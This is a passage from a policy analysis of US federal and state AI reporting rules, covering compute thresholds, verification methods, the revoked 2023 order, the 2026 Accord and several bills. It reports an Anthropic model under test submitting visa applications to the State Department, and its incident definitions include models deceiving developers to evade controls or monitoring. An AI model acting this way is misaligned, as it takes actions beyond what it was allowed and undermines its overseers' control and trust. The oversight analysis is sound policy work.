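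These proposals define a frontier developer largely by how much it spends or earns. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover any company that spends at least $100 million a year on compute to train frontier models or earns at least $500 million a year from AI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The group's fuller plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published three months later, has a narrower test. It requires both $100 million of spending on training in the past year and a model that has used, or will use, at least 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would apply to companies with very large models and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

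The May letter, which uses "or", would probably cover a company that spends $300 million a year improving models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the August plan, which uses "and", would not. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the regulator to review the compute figure at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

Common measures of company size work badly here. Bommasani and colleagues observe that OpenAI and Anthropic have fairly few employees, while a rule aimed at large employers would catch firms that only experiment with AI. They also cite DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model.

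### Checking the developer's figures

So far the government has only the company's word. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and hardly any decided that it did.

A company that rents its chips leaves a second set of records with its cloud provider. The provider knows how many chips the customer had and for how long, and so the most compute the customer could have used. In the 29-day example, 100,000 H100s at full speed could have done 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An auditor could tell from these records that a training run above 10^26 FLOP was possible, but the customer might equally have spent the month running models for the public. If four providers each supplied a quarter of the chips, each one's share would fall below 10^26 FLOP, and someone would have to combine their records to see that such a run was possible. A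 developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to keep these records, so it would be reporting on itself.

Belfield therefore proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive ongoing, anonymised usage reports. One idea he describes is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. An idle chip should respond on time, so a late response from a chip that is supposed to be idle suggests that someone may be using it for an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but nothing about the work. Inspectors could later visit to look for tampering and compare the hardware with the reports.

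Other methods try to establish what kind of work the chips are doing. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, listed several in August 2026:

- Meters inside a data centre record power draw and similar signals, from which an analyst infers the type of workload.
- Security features in the chips themselves support claims about how the owner has used them.
- An automated system re-runs a small sample of the work to see whether the results match what the operator declared.
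- A trusted AI system inspects confidential files, reports only whether the company has kept to its agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of these is ready. IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on the problem, by what it calls optimistic measures, and says they struggle to get hardware to experiment on, since a single rack-scale system can cost over $3 million. Reinforcement learning may also make the metering harder, because much of it consists of a model producing one attempt after another, which could look from the outside like serving customers.

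Chip sales offer a coarser check. IFP wants the US Commerce Department to track where American chips go, and intelligence agencies to look for large foreign clusters with satellites and infrared sensors. But a sales record gives the buyer's address, and a developer in another country can use the chips over the internet. *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, mentions US rules of 16 November 2026 that restrict remote access to advanced American computing through data centres in third countries. Enforcing such rules would require the data centres to know who their customers are, which would also help a government look for unreported training runs.

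For American companies, these technical gaps may matter less than they seem. A false notice leaves evidence in electricity bills, contracts and the memories of several hundred employees, and IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce rules at home. It thinks new technology is needed mainly for agreements between rival countries.

### How much of the research AI does

Even a perfect count of training runs would not show a change in how quickly a company turns compute into capability. AI itself could cause such a change, because companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and propose ideas for the next model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading firms. If that work sped up progress, several jumps in capability could occur between one large training run and the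 next.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks may not reflect how much of their research AI companies have automated, or whether the automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work. Governments could instead ask the companies. A paper by 22 authors proposed such reporting in September 2026. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require developers to tell the US government how they use AI to build new models.

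Americans for Responsible Innovation had worked out the mechanics in its August plan, borrowing them from US securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and report major events between them. Each covered developer would file confidential figures every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and would have four business days after discovering a material change to report it. The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work in each area of research and the share of the AI's output that a person examines. Estimates of how many hours of human work the AI had replaced would only supplement them. No company would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure, which would remove one reason to keep quiet.

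IFP suggests further metrics directly relevant to a capability jump, including the gap in test scores between a company's internal models and the ones it sells. It also wants companies to report how they divide their compute among pre-training, post-training, other research and serving paying customers, which would reveal a surge in reinforcement learning that no threshold had caught. But it wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily and recommends legal duties only for information about managing risk.

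According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would instead require a report on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, "when unprompted" could exempt the usual case, in which staff tell the model to do the research. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force due to make its recommendations by early February 2027, is also considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force's head has made incidents a central priority, but steady automation that goes well is not an incident.

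In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1% in February. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* explains that Claude leads a task if it can go from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. Claude has some part in 90% of the work. Another company could choose a definition between "leads" and "has some part in", and report a much higher or lower share for the same work depending on its choice. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, although it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

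Even an honestly reported figure would be hard to interpret. IFP notes that, despite the steeper trend in Anthropic's own index, Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration across the field as of August 2026. Full automation might only keep progress at its present rate. Officials who saw the share rise from under 1% to 26% would have good reason to send someone to the company, but they could not infer from the rise that a jump was coming.

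A rule about sudden changes is also hard to apply to a gradual rise. Anthropic's share grew by an average of about four percentage points a month, so the company might never have identified a day on which the change became material. In that case, the government would have had to wait for the quarterly filing.

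## Federal reporting in the United States before and after 2025

For slightly less than a year, the United States required AI developers to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. President Biden created the requirement in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department had 90 days to put it into effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Since then, the federal government has depended mainly on what companies agree to tell it.

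### What the 2023 order required

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Presidents have mostly used the act to make suppliers fill government orders before those of other customers. The act also lets the government demand information from companies to judge whether an industry could support national defence.

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The term means a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Each company had to tell the government "on an ongoing basis" about:

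- its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response

Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

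The order required NIST to write guidance on red-team tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any results they already had on whether a model could make biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, find software flaws and build attacks that exploit them, use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

The method of breaking into hospital software would have fallen under the second danger. But the company might not have had to report it, because an engineer who asks a model to check some code is not obviously running a red-team test. The order also set no deadline for reporting results, so a company could have waited weeks and still claimed to be reporting on an ongoing basis.

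The Commerce Secretary was to decide which models and clusters the duty covered, and to update the definition regularly. Until then, the order set three thresholds:

| What it covered | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second at full speed, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

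The cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass the biological threshold in 42 minutes. Even 1,000 H100s, too few to trigger a cluster report, would pass it in three days. Officials therefore could not have used the cluster reports to find developers of dangerous biological models, and would have depended on those developers coming forward.

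The order's wording also left unclear whether a company had to report its first planned run above the threshold, which was a flaw in a rule meant to give early warning. The reporting duty covered planned training, but the interim threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company preparing its first such run could have argued that it did not yet have a covered model. The order's references to planned activities and to companies intending to develop such models weigh against that argument.

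A separate part of the order dealt with foreign developers. It told the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The report would name the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. This part relied on the president's emergency economic powers, and no cloud company had to report until the regulations took effect.

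### What the government collected in 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collected the first reports from AI developers, using the same kind of survey it had long sent to defence suppliers under the Defense Production Act. The White House announced at the end of January 2024 that it was using the act to compel reports. BIS later described the 2024 survey as a pilot.

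The act generally keeps such answers confidential, so the public record shows that BIS demanded information, but not what the companies wrote or what officials did with it.

Few finished models were probably large enough to report. Even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with published training figures in 2024, fell well short of the threshold. Reports on plans for the next generation were probably more informative. Outside estimates put Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, above 10^26 FLOP, and xAI finished its main training run in early January 2025, about two weeks before the revocation. The reporting duty was therefore in force while at least one company was doing the kind of run it was meant to reveal.

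Grok 3 is also an example of how little a cluster report could add. xAI trained it on Colossus, a cluster of about 100,000 H100s in Memphis that the company had publicized. A report would have given officials an exact figure, but they already knew from the news that the cluster existed.

The lower threshold for biology covered a model that a rule limited to the largest training runs would not have. In June 2024 a start-up called EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model for designing proteins, and put its training compute at about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. Few people outside biology would have counted the company among frontier developers.

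### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the one-off survey with a permanent schedule. A company would notify BIS every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP or acquired a large enough cluster, or planned to do either in the next six months. Notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification.

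The questions would cover training, weights and red-team results, as the order did, but BIS could also ask for other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. This would have helped in the hospital example, because officials could have asked about a dangerous ability however the company had found it. After a company had reported, it would also have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters if it had nothing new to declare. Without these confirmations, officials could not tell whether a company had stopped training large models or had forgotten to report.

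The rule kept the 10^26 threshold and raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second. BIS expected it to affect no more than 15 companies.

The schedule would have alerted officials to training runs much more promptly than to new abilities. Suppose a company plans a run for December and notifies BIS on 15 October, giving officials at least six weeks to prepare. The run ends in January, and on 1 February an engineer discovers that the model can break into hospital software. The next notice is due on 15 April, 73 days later. If BIS sends its questions that day, the answers are due on 15 May, and officials may learn of the ability 103 days after the engineer did. They could learn sooner if BIS happened to be asking questions in February or if the company volunteered the information, but no deadline in the rule would require an earlier report.

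A duty to report material changes within days, like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in 2026 for automated research, would have shortened that delay. Under the system BIS designed instead, officials would have known who was training large models and had a legal right to answers, but only once they knew what to ask.

### What the revocation removed

BIS had not finalized its proposed rule when Trump took office, and it never did. Trump ended the instruction to the Commerce Secretary through an order that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The order did not create another reporting duty. Three days later, a further order directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo anything that conflicted with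 the new policy.

Later accounts of the loss can run together duties that companies actually had and duties that officials had only proposed. The table separates them.

| Item | Status before 20 January 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on current and planned training | Duty under the order | Lost |
| Reports on who held model weights and how they protected them | Duty under the order | Lost |
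| Red-team results | Duty under the order | Lost as a duty; some companies still share results by agreement |
| Location and power of large clusters | Duty under the order | Lost |
| Lower threshold for biological models | Part of the order | Lost |
| Quarterly notices that look six months ahead | Proposal | Never in force |
| Deadlines of 30 and seven days for answers | Proposal | Never in force |
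| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Proposal | Never in force |
| Power to demand information under the Defense Production Act | Statute, due to expire on 30 September 2025 | Survived the revocation, but needs periodic renewal by Congress |
| Agreements between companies and the Commerce Department's testers | Voluntary | Survived |

Officials could get some of the lost information from other sources. Developers publish many of their test results when they release a model, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Training plans are harder to replace, because a government tester usually sees a model only after most of its training is over. Losing the lower biological threshold may matter most. A small company working on proteins has less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to have a testing agreement, and officials may not know to ask it for one.

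The surviving statute would let a president restore the reporting duty quickly. Biden imposed it by order without a new law, and a successor could do the same as long as Congress keeps the act's power to collect information in force. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models did not reimpose the duty. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order Trump revoked, but describes its approach as voluntary oversight without licensing.

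### The case against the duty

Republicans in Congress had opposed the use of the Defense Production Act from early on. A House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" in March 2024, and the party promised in its platform that summer to repeal the order.

Their legal objection was that Congress had written the act to secure supplies in wartime and other emergencies. If a president can use it to demand safety tests of a commercial product, he can perhaps demand them of any product with a military use. The order's drafters seem to have expected this objection, since they described the order's purpose as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which presents safety as a matter of supply.

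Supporters could answer that BIS had surveyed whole industries under the act for years, and that filling in a survey is a light burden compared with being told what to manufacture. This argument works better for reporting the number of chips in a cluster, which is an ordinary fact about industrial capacity, than for reporting whether a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon. The weapon question concerns the product's dangers and is less closely linked to supply. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the issue.

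Critics also worried about trade secrets. A government file listing every company's training plans, cluster sites and the defences around its weights would be valuable to a rival and even more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The act's confidentiality rules bind officials but do not prevent theft. The concern looks stronger since June 2026, when an official confirmed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The government could reduce the risk by collecting less. Officials could learn that a company meets a given security standard without holding details of its defences, and the start date and size of a training run would reveal much less to a thief.

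Another complaint was that the government made little use of the reports. Nobody outside government can point to a decision that they changed. Confidentiality partly explains this, but the public record would look the same if nobody had read them. Still, 2024 was a poor test, because the reporting duty was new and few models were near the threshold. Reports also become more useful as they accumulate. With two years of comparable results, an official could have better judged how far Mythos Preview departed from the trend in 2026.

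The legal objection is a reason to put the reporting duty in a statute, and the complaint about unused reports is a reason to hire people to read them. Neither shows that the government was better off without the information. The secrecy objection does count against some of what the order required companies to report, especially the details of how they protected their model weights.

### The Accord

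Twenty months after the revocation, the Trump administration sought assurances from the companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

The companies agreed to work with auditors who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also said they would try to prevent their tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. A company could do all of this without telling the government about a new ability. The model in the hospital example would probably pass such an audit, because it did what the engineer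 asked.

The Accord has no legal force. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports the objection that self-policing becomes riskier as models do more of the work on their own. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says in the article that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays would face the same difficulty and would also worry about losing a client.

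On 3 December administration officials met the signatories to set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports from a White House statement. The commitments are:

- by 31 December 2026, to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place
- by 31 January 2027, to have minimum internal standards for those controls
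- also by 31 January, to "aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet and review compliance

These steps could help a company recognise an ability sooner, if the new team looks for abilities as well as misconduct. They could also get the news to directors faster. But the White House statement describes a review by the company's own board, so officials would still have to wait for the company to tell them what the board had learned.

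### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which ran the 2024 survey and houses CAISI, so the task force's leadership does not include the officials with the most practice at questioning AI companies.

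In mid-October the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", poor corrective action or a failure to take responsibility, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). They were responding to a case in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department. On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

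It is hard to say when a notification is delayed without a deadline. The 2023 order also set no number of days, but it did list what companies had to report. A company that received the October warning would have known that officials were angry about one late report, but it would have had to guess whether they also wanted to hear about a test result, a planned training run or a break-in that caused no damage.

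Michael's job is to fill that gap by building a reporting system for the companies. Stan writes that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Except for the open-ended "other problems," these are all things that have already gone wrong. The 2023 order covered plans and test results, which can exist before anything goes wrong. Unless Michael extends his system to new abilities, a company could comply fully without reporting a model that can hack into hospitals on request.

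Clayton wants a broader, "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed at each step of development, MeriTalk reports. Such a dialogue can cover matters that reporting forms leave out, but it also lets the company decide what to mention. Kupor seems to recognize that risk. In an interview on 12 October, also covered by MeriTalk, he said the government would not wait for companies to say they had done their work. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check and enforce compliance.

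The administration can also pressure a company that stays silent. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* says Michael would use export controls and other executive tools against uncooperative companies. Such a threat may lead a company to report sooner, but it may also lead it to consult its lawyers before contacting the government, particularly if it fears restrictions like those the government put on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

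The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which gives it until 12 February 2027 if the period is counted from the adoption of the charter. The Accord's board committees may have met only once by then. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security, biosecurity and the control of models. That report could give Michael a basis for asking about abilities as well as incidents.

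### Three bills in Congress

A future president could drop these arrangements as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order. A statutory duty would be harder to remove, and by December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three broad bills on frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ considerably in how the government would learn of a new ability.

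The FRONTIER Act relies most on reports from companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and it went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July bill covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and imposes greater duties on larger companies.

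Under the July bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Some events would count even if they harmed nobody, including theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model using deception to evade its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke that behavior. The developer would have to report the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The regulator could ask for more information only after writing further rules, and the bill would give it no power to demand documents.

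The hospital example fits none of those events. It might still reach officials if the developer were one of the largest, of which there are about five. Each of these companies would have to employ a licensed verification organisation, which would have 72 hours to refer a catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An attack on many hospitals could plausibly cause that much harm, but the verifier would first have to find the ability and then judge that it met this standard. There would be no such referral for smaller frontier developers.

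The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced, would create a licensing system under which a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. If they found a new ability, the government would learn of it without waiting for an incident. Approval before release would tell the government less about models deployed internally, which a company can use for months before it applies.

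The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. An evaluator might find the hospital ability before the engineer started work, and would not need the company's permission to tell the government. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, giving them a financial reason to look for problems early.

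Hashim and colleagues report that, under another clause of the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require companies to specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to stay within them. A company would then have to write down the rate of progress it expected. Officials could check each new model against that figure and see when it had exceeded the company's stated rate, which they can seldom do today. The limits would depend on benchmarks that can still distinguish the best models, and on agreement about which harness to use.

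| Bill | How officials would learn of a new ability | When | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July version) | Incident reports; referrals from verifiers at the largest companies | Within 72 hours of an incident or a verifier's finding | An ability that works as its user intended and that no verifier has judged catastrophic |
| MONITOR | Evaluation for a licence | Before release | Abilities in models that the company uses only internally |
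| SAFE AI | Tests by government staff inside the company | Before internal deployment | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out, or that appear after them |

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed a narrower House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, to track how well frontier systems can do AI research for their developers without human help. Notices based on training compute don't measure this ability. Officials would still need other sources for cyber or biological abilities.

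None of the three broad bills would now override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Under the version Trahan summarized on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is a substantial change for early warning because the July version could have removed companies' existing reporting duties, while the duties it created depended on a regulator that did not yet exist.

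The November elections improved the bills' chances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, supporters would still need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Only the SAFE AI Act currently has sponsors from both parties.

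Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after enactment. If it became law on 1 March 2027, government evaluators might not start work inside the companies until September 2028. Almost immediately after enactment, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model, but until the evaluators started work, the Secretary would need another source to learn that a model should be halted.

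## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have laws that require frontier developers to report some of what they know. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. Both later laws copy most of California's definitions and so have most of the same gaps.

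California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that prompt incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies). But most of the law's reporting duties begin with an injury or a product launch, and a new ability can exist for months before either.

### Who has to report in California

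SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run meant to exceed that number. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so post-training can bring a developer under the law. SB 53 does not require notice of training runs, so the developer would not have to tell the state that it had crossed the threshold.

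Extra duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. Developers with less revenue are exempt from these duties, however capable their models are. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

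### Four kinds of incident

Much of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition uses the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

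The definition treats biology and hacking differently. If a model gives expert help to an amateur making a pathogen, the risk can count even though a person is in charge throughout. If a criminal directs a model step by step as it breaks into hospitals, the attack has human oversight and probably does not count. A jump in cyber ability is therefore easier to leave out of a report than a jump in biological ability.

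The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

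In California, an incident that harms nobody must be reported only if it involves serious deception of the developer. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it to the state until someone was hurt, whereas the theft alone would qualify under the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would also qualify in California only if it caused an injury or enormous damage, or involved such deception.

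A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the office. On the office's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law gives the office no power to demand test results or question the developer's staff.

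The state can penalise only large frontier developers for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold. The fine alone would not persuade such a company to report something it badly wanted to hide, though a public lawsuit might cost it much more.

### Reports before and after release

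A developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

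An existing system card can serve as the report, so the largest companies have had to change little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI bills, finds that the states' more ambitious bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53 makes that practice harder to abandon. But each large developer defines "substantial modification" in its own framework, and the definition might not include a better harness or another round of post-training.

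Internal use can trigger a report sooner. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It may choose another "reasonable" schedule without the office's agreement if it informs the office in writing.

The duty to submit these summaries is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring notice of a capability jump. A summary can describe a new ability before the model is released or has harmed anyone. The summaries are also confidential, so the company has less reason to remove details that would help rivals or attackers.

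However, the summary covers only risk from the company's own use. In the hospital example, most of the danger comes from outsiders who might obtain the model or build one like it. The company could study that danger carefully without having to send the state a summary. It would have to send one if it considered whether its own agents, working unsupervised, might break into hospitals and cause catastrophic harm.

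The duty also covers only assessments that the company has made. A large developer can't easily avoid making any, because it must explain in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, but it can largely choose which models to assess and how often. The summary need not include test scores, name the model or compare it with the previous one. A company could accurately write that the risk remained low because its monitoring was good, without mentioning that the model's hacking skill had risen sharply.

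### The first year

California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential portal run by its cyber security centre. The portal's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no count of filings. Both kinds of filing are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, but the law does not require it to include the summaries. So even after the first report, the public may not know whether any company told the state about a capability jump in 2026.

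Enforcement should be easier to follow because the Attorney General must bring a civil action to collect a penalty, but violations are harder to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued before the law took effect that it offered no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

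*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists important choices that were still open in November 2026, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. The report supports California's approach of trusting companies to design their safety practices while officials check the companies' claims. But it says the state still needs to get better at evaluating models and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

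The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Its recommendations could bring more companies under the law, but the review may not help much with early warning because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

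### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

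| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
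| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

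A company in New York or Illinois must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it cannot wait until it has finished investigating. Both states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to register its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, one of them responsible for answering official inquiries. The developer does not have to list its models or planned training runs. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that New York has opened a portal where companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027. The state's new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT).

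DIGIT can also write rules, and the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could try to require prompt notice of new dangerous abilities without another statute. The act's examples of additional requirements mostly concern incidents and frameworks, so a company might argue in court that such a rule went too far. Still, no other provision in the three laws offers such a direct way to require such notice.

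Illinois requires more checking. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer has 30 days from receiving the audit report to publish a redacted version and send that version to the state.

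The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, not what its models can do. An audit might reveal that a company assessed a dangerous ability but left it out of a quarterly summary. Officials could learn of the omission a year or more after the assessment, which might help them punish the company but would be too late for a warning. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the audit and framework requirements begin on 1 January 2028. The act gives no later start date for incident reports or internal-use summaries, so those duties begin in 2027.

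### A cyber ability that harms nobody

Suppose the engineer in the hospital example discovers the model's ability on 1 February 2027, when all three laws are in force. The company is a large frontier developer and the model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The test ran on the company's own computers and harmed nobody.

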